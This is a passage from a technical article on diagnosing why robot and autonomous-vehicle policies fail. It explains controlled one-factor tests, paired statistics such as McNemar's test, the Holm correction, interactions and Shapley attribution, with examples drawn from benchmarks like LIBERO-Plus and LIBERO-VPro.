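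Running 100 trials for every failure would be impractical on a real robot, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs only one run. In a test on 150 simulated failures from a cube-stacking task, the classifier agreed with the human label in 93.9% of the 147 clear cases, or 92.0% of all 150 if the three uncertain ones count as errors. On a real robot, people could classify 51 of 58 failures, and the classifier was right about 49 of those 51.

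The two people who judged the simulated failures had helped design the method, although they did not see the classifier's output. Xu and colleagues describe their categories as a practical division of responsibility and say the audits do not establish complete physical causes. The classifier also has no "unknown" category, so it may attribute a failure that began with a faulty camera to the grasp or the policy.

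## Testing one suspected cause at a time

Even if engineers know that the network was at fault, they still have to find out what in the scene led to its mistake. They can use targeted tests like the one Fremont and colleagues ran with shadows on and off. These tests can be hard to interpret because a run can turn out differently the second time even if nothing is changed, and removing a shadow or an obstacle often changes something else as well.

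### Designing the test

The engineers first write down the hypothesis and the result that would refute it. "Shadows confuse the network" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A better version is "with shadows off, at least half of the failed runs will stay within 1.5 m of the line". They should set the threshold before the test, or they may be tempted to treat 8 repaired runs out of 40 as confirmation.

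The hypothesis should also predict something that rival explanations do not. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instruction harmed the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT less than most other changes did. The policy might cope well with new wording, or it might make little use of the instruction. To separate these explanations, the researchers deleted the instruction. On one group of tasks, the success rate stayed about the same, which only the second explanation predicts. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, the robot usually still went for the original one.

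Next, the engineers hold everything constant except the suspected cause. For the vehicle on the line, this includes the hour, the sky, the starting position, the controller and the random seeds, which are the numbers from which a program generates its random draws. A simulator may draw random numbers for traffic or camera noise, and many VLA policies compute each action from random noise. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) compares two ways of computing a robot's actions by testing both from the same initial conditions with the same policy noise. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) likewise matches seeds and starting states when it removes parts of a robot system one at a time. Giving each source of randomness its own seed helps, because if they all share one, deleting a pedestrian can change the random numbers that everything else in the scene receives.

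The engineers then change the one factor and compare each run with the re-run of the same scene. The two runs start the same, but once the vehicle steers differently, its camera records different images and the runs diverge. This divergence is part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

Two runs with the same seed can differ. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that when researchers ran unchanged robot policies twice on the same seeds, between 28% and 58% of the pairs had different outcomes. In a companion study, even the first camera images differed within pairs, and the researchers did not find the cause. A targeted test therefore needs a third set of runs, in which the engineers rerun the failed cases without changing anything.

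### Forty failures, run again

Suppose the engineers have 40 failures of the vehicle on the line (all numbers in this example are invented). They run all 40 again unchanged, and 34 fail. They run them once more with the shadow removed, and 6 fail. Someone who compares the 6 with the original 40 would credit the change with 34 repairs. But 6 of the original failures disappeared without any change, so the right comparison is between 34 and 6, a net gain of 28. The pairs break down like this:

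| | Passes without the shadow | Fails without the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when unchanged | 29 | 5 |
| Passes when unchanged | 5 | 1 |

The 10 pairs with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about which version is better. The other 30 do, and 29 of them changed for the better. If the shadow made no difference, each of these 30 pairs would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test computes how often coin tosses would be at least this lopsided. With b changes in one direction and c in the other,

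p = 2 × [ sum over i from 0 to min(b, c) of (b + c choose i) ] × (1/2)^(b + c)

For counts of 29 and 1, the sum is 1 + 30 = 31, so p = 62/2³⁰, or about 6 in 100 million. *When One Step Is Enough* uses this formula for fewer than 25 changed pairs and an approximation for more. For these 30 pairs, the approximation would give about 8 in 10 million, which leads to the same conclusion.

The paired difference (b − c)/n, used in *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), measures how much the shadow matters, which the p-value does not. Here it is 28/40, or 70 percentage points. The definition of a root cause used here is based on a slightly different measure, the share of failures that the change removes. Of the 34 runs that failed again, 29 (85%) passed without the shadow, well above the threshold of one half.

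Some failures disappear when scenes are rerun because the search selected scenes that had failed partly by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes make the vehicle fail 90% of the time, and the other 900 make it fail 5% of the time. One run of each produces about 90 failures from the hard scenes and 45 from the easy ones. If engineers rerun these 135 scenes, about 81 of the hard ones and 2 of the easy ones fail again, so nearly 40% of the failures disappear without any fix. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A guided search can make it worse, because it tries many similar scenes and keeps those with the lowest scores, which are partly due to bad luck.

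This is also why the original failures can't serve as the comparison in McNemar's test. All 40 runs were selected because they failed, so any change in outcome can only be an improvement. An edit with no effect would still appear to repair the 6 runs that pass by chance, and it would break none. The test would then give p = 2/64 = 0.031, which many researchers would accept as significant. This problem would not arise in a simulator that repeats every run exactly, because the unchanged re-runs would all fail again, but the engineers have to do those re-runs to know whether they do.

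### Was it needed, and is it enough?

Removing the shadow from failed runs shows whether the failures depended on it. Adding a shadow to successful runs tests whether it is enough to cause a failure in otherwise harmless scenes. The engineers could take 40 successful runs without a shadow and repeat each one both unchanged and with a shadow added. If 2 fail unchanged and 12 fail with the shadow, a shadow is usually not enough to cause a failure. Most failures in the group depended on the shadow, but they probably also depended on something else, such as the shadow's angle.

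The two answers lead to different decisions. If the shadow was needed for these failures, hiding it would prevent them. If the shadow is rarely enough to cause a failure, a warning on every sunny afternoon would usually be a false alarm. A factor can also be enough without being needed. Thick fog might make almost any run fail, yet have nothing to do with a group of failures under clear skies.

When engineers add a suspected cause to successful runs, it's better to choose runs that resemble the failures in hour, place and starting angle. Adding a shadow to runs at noon, on the easiest part of the line, would understate the shadow's effect. A removal test can also mislead if a run has two causes that are each enough to make it fail, because the run will still fail after engineers remove only one of them.

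### A runway marking, a wall and some chairs

Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed several of their diagnoses by changing the scene or the image. Some of their tests were full closed-loop runs. In others, they only gave the network an altered picture and looked at its output:

| Change | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the runway marking with a patch in the color of the runway | closed-loop run | the aircraft stayed on the runway |
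| Run at 9 pm instead of in the morning | closed-loop run | the aircraft stayed on the runway |
| Blend the morning marking into a night image by degrees | single images | the fainter the marking, the smaller the error in the estimated offset |
| Start the indoor robot farther from the chairs it had hit | closed-loop run | the robot reached its goal |
| Give a wall the color of a different wall | single image | the network chose a waypoint on the floor instead of inside the wall |

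The evidence about the marking is the strongest because it comes from both covering the marking and adding it. Covering the marking in the morning prevented the failure, so the marking was necessary for the failure. Adding the morning marking to a night image brought the error back, so at that spot the marking was enough to make the estimate wrong. The error also grew with the brightness of the marking, which would be unlikely if something else were responsible. The night run alone would have been weak evidence, since darkness changes the whole image.

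The addition test used single images, however, so it does not show that a bright runway marking at night would make an aircraft leave the runway. Pasting a piece of a morning image into a night image also creates a bright area in a dark picture, and the network might react to any bright area. To rule this out, a tester could use a control edit, which makes the same kind of change without adding or removing the suspected cause. For the addition test, the tester would paste a piece of bare runway from the morning image, of the same size and in the same place. For the morning test, the tester would put an identical patch on bare runway nearby, leaving the marking visible. Chakraborty and Bansal report neither control.

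They also tested the patch on a run from one starting state, but the failures came from a whole region of states. Recomputing the tube with the marking covered would show how much of that region disappears, which is what the definition of a root cause requires.

Chakraborty and Bansal suspected that the chairs blocked too much of the robot's view, so they moved the robot back. The network then chose a better waypoint, but the robot had more room to turn as well as a clearer view, so the test does not show which change helped. To separate the two, a tester could leave the robot in its original position, keep the chairs solid, and hide from the camera only the parts that block the view of the floor beyond. If the robot then avoids the chairs, the blocked view was the problem. If it still hits them, it may need more room. Hiding the chairs completely would make a collision harder to interpret,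 because the network would see nothing to avoid.

Recoloring the wall shows that its color affected the waypoint in that image. Chakraborty and Bansal conclude that the network had somehow mistaken the original wall for open space. That is plausible, but the new color may also have changed the contrast between the wall and the floor. The test also did not include driving the robot with the recolored wall.

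### An empty coffee mug

A pattern in the errors can suggest a hypothesis, and a good simulator makes that hypothesis quick to test. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used a simulator to examine an image classifier, a network that names the main object in a picture. They rendered a coffee mug from many angles and colored each part of its surface by the classifier's accuracy when that part was visible. This heatmap showed lower accuracy when the inside of the mug was visible.

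Coffee mugs in the classifier's training photos usually had coffee in them, so the researchers suspected that the network relied partly on the contents and that an empty mug misled it. They wrote a tool that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it only from viewpoints where the inside was visible. If the contents did not matter, changing the liquid should not have changed the prediction for any viewpoint.

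The classifier's answer stayed the same for only 20.7% of the viewpoints when the liquid in the mug changed. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. More water shifted its answers toward "bucket", and more milk shifted them toward "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the hypothesis to these results in less than a day.

The direction of these shifts is better evidence than the 20.7%, because trying more liquids gives each prediction more chances to change. Even on a plain white background, the classifier recognized the researchers' model of a mug only 13.4% of the time, so many of its predictions may have been so uncertain that any small change to the image could alter them. A control edit, such as a change in the table's color that alters about as many pixels as the liquid does, would show how unstable the predictions were.

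The experiment shows that the mug's contents influence the prediction, but not that missing coffee explains the lower accuracy for views of the inside. To show this, Leclerc and colleagues would have to demonstrate that filling the mug with coffee raises the accuracy for these views to that for the others. The classifier does not steer anything, so the experiment does not measure an effect on a closed-loop system.

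Editing the 3D scene still has an advantage over editing the finished image. Leclerc and colleagues note that image edits often leave artifacts and look unrealistic. If a tester instead adds a liquid to the scene before rendering, the simulator computes its reflections and shading to match the rest of the scene.

### Changing one factor at a time in robot policies

Researchers have applied one-factor changes to recent robot policies on a large scale. Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and varied seven factors separately: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. The resulting benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, has 10,030 test scenes. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action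 Models*, list results for π0.5, which the original study did not include. These are the success rates, in percent, for five of the seven factors:

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose | Lighting | Sensor noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 49.9 | 69.9 |
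| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 86.7 | 86.0 |

The policies nearly always succeed on the original tasks, so these are addition tests. They show how often a change is enough to make a policy fail, but do not identify the cause of any past failure. The differences between columns also depend on how much the researchers changed each factor, and changes in camera angle and blur have no common unit. *RoboSeed* (2026), which tests another policy on the same benchmark, warns that comparing the categories does not establish causes, because they differ in difficulty and composition.

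Fei and colleagues also removed scenes that all or most policies had solved, so the remaining ones should look harder than a random sample. This seems to have mattered little for OpenVLA-OFT, whose rates before and after the removal differ by at most 5.3 percentage points. Results on the benchmark have improved quickly. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) describes a system that learns from a video demonstration and succeeded in 115 of 120 LIBERO-Plus scenes.

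### Lighting

"Lighting" covers several factors that a tester should change separately. LIBERO-Plus has one setting each for the color of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights, and whether the robot arm and the objects cast shadows. The shadow setting comes closest to changing only one factor. Changing the light's direction also moves every shadow and highlight, so a tester who suspects the direction should repeat the change with shadows off.

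In a real room, it is harder to change one property of the lighting at a time. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, compared robot policies that used different image networks. In one condition, an extra bulb above the scene brightened it but also cast shadows across the workspace. A policy with the image network MVP scored 93.75% at dispensing soap under normal light and 8.33% with the bulb, over 12 trials each. Comparing the networks didn't require separating the effects of brightness and shadows, but finding the cause of the drop would. A suitable control would be an equally bright lamp behind a diffuser, which softens the shadows. The camera's exposure should also be fixed, because automatic exposure can partly cancel a change in brightness.

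Another comparison can show why a factor has little effect. In the LIBERO-Plus study, the success rates of several policies fell by only about 10 percentage points under new lighting, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the camera on the robot's wrist was helping them. They replaced the images from the camera that films the whole scene with black frames, and three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs. When the images from both cameras were black, success fell to nearly zero.

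This shows that the wrist camera provides a lot of useful information, but not that its images change less under new lighting. The performance of OpenVLA-OFT dropped more under new lighting in the version without a wrist camera, but that version was trained separately and could differ in other ways. The most direct test would be to give one policy images with the new lighting from one camera and the old lighting from the other, then switch which camera has the new lighting.

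### Shape and position

Moving or reshaping an object changes both the image and the physical task. If a tester widens an obstacle in the vehicle's path, the obstacle looks different in the image, but the vehicle also has less room to pass and might crash even with perfect vision. The tester can check whether it would by running the changed scene with the true position in place of the network's estimate.

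Tests on robot arms can also change two possible causes at once. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests six policies in about 196,000 simulated runs, some with a deformed target object. Twisting the object lowered success by 11 to 23 percentage points. The twisted object looked unfamiliar, but it may also have been harder to grip. Many simulators store one shape for drawing an object and another for computing contact, so a tester could twist only the drawn shape, then only the contact shape, and see which change causes the failures.

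Another comparison in LIBERO-VPro comes close to testing a single cause. When the researchers changed an object's actual pose, for instance by turning a bowl upside down, π0.5 succeeded in 30.3% of runs. When they left the object alone but altered the image so that the bowl appeared both upright and inverted, it succeeded in 83.7%. The policy therefore seems to struggle mainly with the different movements a turned object requires, rather than with an unclear image.

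LIBERO-VPro tested the effect of position by moving the target object and putting a different object, a distractor, in its old place. Success fell from 97.2% to 22.25% for π0.5 and from 97.0% to 4.25% for OpenVLA-OFT. When the distractor shared only the target's color, both policies still succeeded in about 93% of runs. Runs in which the gripper touched only the distractor were also much more common when the distractor was in the target's old place, as one would expect if the policies had learned to reach for a familiar position. On a real robot arm, two policies succeeded in 1 of 40 runs with such a distractor, compared with 36 of 40 in the normal scene.

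But the test both moves the target and adds an object. A control for this is to move the target and leave its old place empty. If the arm still reaches for the empty spot, moving the target is enough to cause the failure, and the distractor only gives the gripper something to touch. Fei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LIBERO-Plus. Moving the target lowered success sharply, while adding unfamiliar objects made little difference for five of the policies. This suggests that the move matters more, although the two benchmarks differ in how far they move objects.

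Camera position also needs careful testing, because moving a camera back makes every object look smaller and shows more of the background. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the parts of the robot's setup separately. At the same severity level, eight policies had an average success rate of 44.8% with a shifted camera position, 59.6% with a different camera orientation and 77.7% with a different field of view. If a tester changed all three together, they could tell that the camera mattered but not how much each change affected success.

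### Sensor noise and delay

A program can add noise to the finished image without changing the scene, but most kinds of noise change more than one property of the image. LIBERO-Plus simulates motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass. Its fog lowers the contrast but also brightens the image, and its zoom blur darkens the edges. To find out whether fog causes failures by hiding detail, a tester could brighten the clear image by the same amount and check whether the robot still succeeds. If the noise is random, both runs in a pair should use the same random pattern wherever noise is present.

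When part of an image is covered, the network might react to the cover instead of the missing information. LIBERO-VPro controls for this by masking different things in turn. With the target object masked, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.41% of runs. Masks around the gripper and the points of contact lowered its success to 47.54%, and for all six policies, masking the gripper itself lowered success the most. A mask alone is evidently not enough to make the policy fail, so what it hides must matter. The comparison isn't perfect, because the gripper's mask has to move with the gripper.

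*LIBERO-VPro* treats high success with a hidden target as a possible sign that the policy reaches for a remembered position. This explanation fits the results with the distractor.

A camera can also deliver a sharp image too late. LIBERO-VPro tests this by delaying one camera's images while keeping the other's current. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37% of runs with the scene camera delayed and 11% with the wrist camera delayed. Delaying only one camera introduces a second change, because the two cameras then show different moments and contradict each other. Delaying both by the same amount would remove this contradiction, although the robot's joint readings would still be newer than the images.

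How much a delay matters depends on the task. On the real arm, delaying the scene camera by one planning cycle lowered π0.5's success rate from 100% to 20% at picking up and placing an object. With the same delay, it still succeeded in all 10 runs when it only had to move an object from one side to the other.

In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a related delay inside the policy. To save time, a VLA policy can reuse its analysis of an old image for several actions. When they refreshed this analysis every 2 seconds instead of every 0.2 seconds, success fell from 97.5% to 61.4%. They point out that many policies put the robot's joint positions in the same input as the image. Reusing the analysis then makes the joint positions out of date too, and an engineer might blame the camera for an error caused by old joint positions. To control for this, the engineer can update the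 joint positions at every step and reuse only the image analysis.

### Testing many suspects

If an engineer tests 20 suspected causes, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, the researchers re-ran an unedited policy on 16 scenes of a task with butter, using the same seeds, and its successes dropped from 14 to 8. McNemar's test gives p = 0.031 for this difference, although nobody had changed the policy.

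*Measure First, Then Allocate* uses the Holm correction to reduce such false alarms. The engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the engineer raises it to match. With three tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the adjusted values are 0.012, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first suspect is significant at the 5% level. The shadow in the invented example would still be significant, since even 20 times its p-value is about one in a million. The engineer has to decide in advance which tests to count together, because leaving out the unsuccessful ones afterward would make the multipliers too small.

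McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. The vehicle's 40 failures might include 10 near-copies of one scene, which a guided search can easily produce. Those would count as 10 pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) has the same problem because it tests each scene three times. It therefore relies mainly on a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the results, and it always keeps a scene's three tests together when drawing them. The engineer could keep near-copies together in the same way.

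Small tests have the opposite weakness, since they can miss real causes. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test with n pairs will detect 80% of the time. If q is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ,

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √(q/n)

If the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs (q = 0.3), the smallest change in failure rate that the test can reliably detect is about 24 percentage points with 40 pairs and 8 with 400. A test of 40 pairs would probably miss a factor that causes one failure in ten, so finding "no significant effect" is not enough to rule that factor out.

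A correction for the number of tests can't account for the ideas the engineers considered and dropped while looking through the images. They can address this by setting aside part of the group before they look at it. They might study 40 failures, choose the explanation that fits best, and test it on 40 others that nobody has examined. If removing the shadow repairs 29 failures in the first set but only 5 in the second, the engineers have probably described a peculiarity of the first 40 runs.

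## When several causes act together

A one-factor test measures a factor's effect while the rest of the scene stays fixed. In a different scene, the same factor can have a different effect. Stratus clouds made TaxiNet worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm, so comparing clear and cloudy skies at only one of those hours would have led a tester to the wrong conclusion about the other. Leclerc and colleagues found a similar case when they tested their image classifier on renderings of an orange, varying the background and zoom level and averaging over many poses. The classifier was generally very accurate at 2x zoom, but it failed at that zoom in a well-lit mountain landscape. When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians say that the two interact.

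### How much would removing one factor help?

Suppose a robot has to work in fog with a blurred camera. Its risk, meaning the probability that a run fails, is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Sharp camera | Blurred camera |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Fog alone adds 0.10 to the risk and blur alone adds 0.15. A tester who tried only one factor at a time would expect a risk of about 0.35 with both, which is less than half the true value.

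Sobolewski and colleagues measure each factor by what its removal would achieve in the situation at hand:

removal benefit of k = (risk with all present factors) − (risk with k removed and the others still present)

The removal benefit of fog is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and that of blur is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. They add up to 1.15, although removing both factors would lower the risk by only 0.70. The sum is too large because part of the risk arises only when fog and blur occur together:

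0.80 − 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.45

Removing either factor gets rid of this part, so the benefit of each removal includes it. Each figure is correct for an engineer who makes only that repair, but adding the two would count this part twice.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the shares of a disease attributed to several exposures can total more than 100%. It solves this by giving combinations of causes their own shares. In the robot example, which had 80 failures in 100 runs, this method would attribute 10 failures to fog alone, 15 to blur alone and 45 to the two together. The remaining 10 would have happened without either.

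If every share has to belong to a single factor, engineers can use the Shapley value. They imagine adding the factors to a clean scene one at a time and credit each factor with the rise in risk when it enters, averaged over all possible orders. Fog adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its share is 0.325. Blur adds 0.15 or 0.60, so its share is 0.375. Together they make 0.70, the whole excess over the clean scene. For n factors the formula is

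share of k = sum over all sets S without k of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ risk(S and k) − risk(S) ]

where |S| is the number of factors in S. *AutoCF* (2026) applies this formula to floods with three drivers and simulates all eight combinations of them. It keeps negative shares, which can occur when one driver weakens the effect of others, because without them the shares would not add up to the total.

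### When either factor is enough

Now suppose that the risk is 0.10 with neither fog nor blur, as before, but 0.80 with fog alone, blur alone, or both. When both are present, removing only one leaves the risk at 0.80, so a one-factor test would find no effect from either, even though removing both would prevent seven in eight failures. This is overdetermination, where more than one cause is sufficient for the same outcome.

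The choice of measure therefore depends on what the engineers want to know:

| Question | Calculation | First example (fog, blur) | Second example (fog, blur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would one repair help now? | removal benefit | 0.55, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
| How much harm would the factor do in a clean scene? | risk with it alone, minus risk with neither | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| How much would repairing both help? | risk with both, minus risk with neither | 0.70 | 0.70 |
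| How can the total be divided between the factors? | Shapley value | 0.325, 0.375 | 0.35, 0.35 |

The Shapley value is the easiest of these to misread, because a cause's share can differ from the gain from removing that cause. In the second example, fog has a share of 0.35, but clearing the fog gains nothing.

The two examples also differ in which factors count as root causes, defined here as factors whose removal prevents most failures in a group. In the first, fog and blur both qualify, since removing fog prevents 55 of every 80 failures and removing blur prevents 60. In the second, only the pair qualifies. This is why Yaacov and colleagues look for explanations that are sets of obstacles.

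Finding such a set can take many runs, because 10 obstacles have 1,024 subsets. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) tries to avoid an exhaustive search in two driving simulators whose cars have neural controllers. It ranks candidate causes by responsibility, which is usually defined as 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of other things that must change before this one makes a difference. In the second fog example, fog and blur would each have a responsibility of 1/2, even though each has a removal benefit of zero.

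### How often do factors interact?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how causes combine, partly because they compare the combined result with different baselines. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, compared it with the result of the harder factor alone. In simulation, the success rate for 16 of 21 pairs of changes was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. On a real robot, a new table texture lowered success from 91.7% to 52.8%. Adding a new background to the new texture gave 55.6%, and adding new distractor objects instead gave 50.0%. They concluded that researchers can mostly study such factors separately.

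The real-robot figures are too uncertain to support this. If the changes acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor, and the expected rates would be 51.2% with the background and 46.4% with the distractors. The design implies about 36 runs per condition, so these predictions differ from the results by only one or two runs. The conclusion also doesn't follow for an engineer choosing repairs. If two harmful changes together are no worse than the harder one alone, repairing the easier one won't improve the success rate until the harder one is repaired too.

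Fei and colleagues used the multiplication rule as their baseline and found that, when two changes were combined, the policy OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than the rule predicts.

Average success rates can also hide interactions completely. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six robot policies on 400 simulated scenes with six changes: camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image noise, errors in carrying out movements, and a reworded instruction. They ran every scene with each change alone and then with all six together, using the same settings. In an emergent failure, the robot succeeds with each change alone but fails with all six together. In a compensated success, it fails with at least one change alone but succeeds with all six together.

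For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.50% of scenes were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. Because these nearly cancel, the success rate with all six changes differed by only 0.25 percentage points from the share of scenes that had passed all six single tests, even though more than a quarter of the scenes had a different outcome. For another policy, VLA-JEPA, at mild severity, three quarters of the failures with all six changes were in scenes that had passed all six single tests.

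Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Three of the policies, including VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random. If such a policy succeeded 95% of the time whatever the conditions, it would still fail at least one of the six single tests in 26% of scenes. It would then usually pass the combined test, so about 25% of scenes would count as compensated successes without any interaction. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of these three policies with new random seeds, and the rates changed by less than 3 points. But chance would also give stable rates, so it would be better to check whether the *same* scenes changed outcome again. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is more convincing because it isn't one of the three. The combined test applies all six changes at once, so it can't show which two or three of them caused an emergent failure.

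### Testing combinations without testing all of them

The most thorough approach is a full factorial design, in which the tester runs every combination of settings. Six factors that can each be present or absent have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running each combination 100 times would take more than five days at 1.2 minutes per run, the speed of the emergency braking simulator. Ten factors would take 85 days. The number of combinations grows even faster when factors have several severity levels. In an example from *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), three image changes with six levels each have 216 combinations. Four such changes have 1,296.

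A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen part of the combinations. With fog, blur and darkness, for instance, a tester could run only four of the eight: each factor alone, and all three together. To estimate the effect of darkness, the tester subtracts the average risk of the two conditions without darkness from the average of the two with it. Suppose that darkness is harmless and that fog and blur have the risks in the first example. The estimate is then

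(0.10 + 0.80)/2 − (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225

Darkness seems to add 0.225 to the risk, even though it is harmless. The only condition with both fog and blur was also dark, so the design can't separate the effect of darkness from the interaction between fog and blur. Larger designs can reduce this problem. With five factors, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and every pairwise interaction, if effects that require three or more factors are negligible.

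If the aim is to find failures rather than measure effects, a covering array needs far fewer runs. It is a list of tests in which every pair of settings (or every triple, or larger set) occurs at least once. The four runs above already cover every pair for three factors, and six runs are enough for ten factors. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses covering arrays for factors with discrete values, such as a car's color, and falsification for continuous ones.

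NIST's evidence comes from ordinary software, where a fault typically lies in a branch that runs only when certain conditions are true. A neural network has no such branches for individual scene factors. Five mild changes might each reduce its accuracy slightly and together cause it to fail, so there is no strong reason to expect the same limit of six to hold.

Arif and colleagues instead predict the larger combinations. They test all single changes and pairs of changes, then train a random forest on the results to estimate accuracy under three or four changes. On five classification tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy over groups of combinations was mostly below 7 percentage points, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer evaluations of the network. These averages are useful for estimating overall reliability but less so for diagnosis, because a failure that requires three particular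 changes does not appear in the forest's training data. None of the five tasks involved closed-loop control.

### Estimating removal benefits from one image

Even a small factorial design requires many re-runs, and a robot already working in fog can't restart its task from exactly the same state. Sobolewski and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate removal benefits from the current camera image and the instruction.

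The model starts with features from the image-and-text network SigLIP. A small network condenses them into 32 numbers that represent the scene. Another produces four numbers for each type of corruption, such as fog or blur. A third predicts the risk of failure from all these numbers. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the program sets the four fog numbers to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and predicts the risk again. The drop in predicted risk is the estimated removal benefit. Sobolewski and colleagues call this a latent intervention because it changes the model's internal representation, not the scene.

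Zeroing the fog numbers is a reasonable substitute for removing the fog only if zero really means "no fog" to the model. Several parts of the training encourage this, and the researchers retrained the model without each one to see what it contributed:

| Part of the training | Result for OpenVLA without it |
|---|---|
| each block of four numbers must reveal whether its corruption is present | detection accuracy fell from 99.4% to 49.3%, and the error for single corruptions rose to 0.370 |
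| each block must be near zero when its corruption is absent | the error hardly changed, but the average size of "absent" blocks rose from 0.31 to 30.3 |
| predictions after zeroing must match those for images without the corruption | the error for single corruptions rose from 0.092 to 0.132 |
| an opposing network tries to detect corruption from the scene numbers, and training makes this harder | the error hardly changed, but a test for leaked information rose from 75.1 to 99.8 |

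In the leakage test, a score of 50 means that the scene numbers contain no information about the corruptions, and 100 means that they reveal them completely. Even the full model scored 75.1, so the separation is far from complete. This separation also seems to matter less for accuracy than requiring predictions to match real uncorrupted images.

The training data came from ten simulated tasks with six corruptions: changed lighting, a different table, a shifted camera view, an added object, blur and fog. The researchers applied the corruptions singly, in all 15 pairs and in two sets of three, which made 23 conditions. They ran 100 episodes in each condition and 200 clean episodes for each of two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, a total of 2,500 episodes per policy.

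They compared the estimates with the differences between measured failure rates. For images with more than one corruption, the table gives the average error and the regret, which is the removal benefit lost by repairing the corruption that the method ranked first instead of the best one:

| Method | OpenVLA: error | OpenVLA: regret | π0.5: error | π0.5: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobolewski and colleagues | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
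| One predictor without separate representations | 0.265 | 0.256 | 0.169 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.252 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0.310 | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.292 | 0.107 | 0.307 | 0.026 |

Some of the error of 0.101 may be noise in the measurements. The researchers used a fifth of the episodes for testing, or about 20 per condition, so a difference between two measured rates could easily be off by 0.1.

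For OpenVLA, the benefit of removing two corruptions together was often much larger than the sum of their separate benefits. With changed lighting and a shifted view, the model estimated a benefit of 0.04 for repairing the lighting, 0.19 for repairing the view, and 0.86 for repairing both, close to the measured joint benefit of 0.85. These failures were in fact overdetermined, since OpenVLA failed in 85% of episodes with only the lighting changed and in 96% with only the view shifted. For π0.5, which was sensitive mainly to blur, the separate benefits roughly summed to the joint benefit.

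### Language models as judges of blame

The last three rows of the results are for vision-language models used as judges. Each model received the image to be judged, a pair of clean examples, and one successful and one failed example for each corruption. It then gave every corruption it detected a responsibility score from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by 10 and treated as a removal benefit.

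The stronger judges detected the corruptions with more than 90% accuracy, so their large errors came mostly from misjudging the corruptions' effects. They had seen few examples of how the policy behaved, while the trained model had learned from about 1,500 episodes of it. The question also put the judges at a disadvantage, because when bad lighting and a shifted view are each enough to make a robot fail, a judge could sensibly call both highly responsible even though the removal benefit of each is close to zero. It would be fairer to give the judges the policy's failure rates and ask them directly, "How much would the risk fall if only the lighting were repaired?"

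The judges were better at choosing what to repair first. Sol and Opus 5 lost about 0.1 on average with OpenVLA and less than 0.03 with π0.5. Terra had the smallest average error of the three but made the worst choices, so a low error does not guarantee a useful ranking.

### The hardware test and its limits

Sobolewski and colleagues also trained a version of their model on 150 episodes of the cube-and-bowl task with the real robot arm. They dimmed the room and added an object physically, but added blur and fog to the camera images by software:

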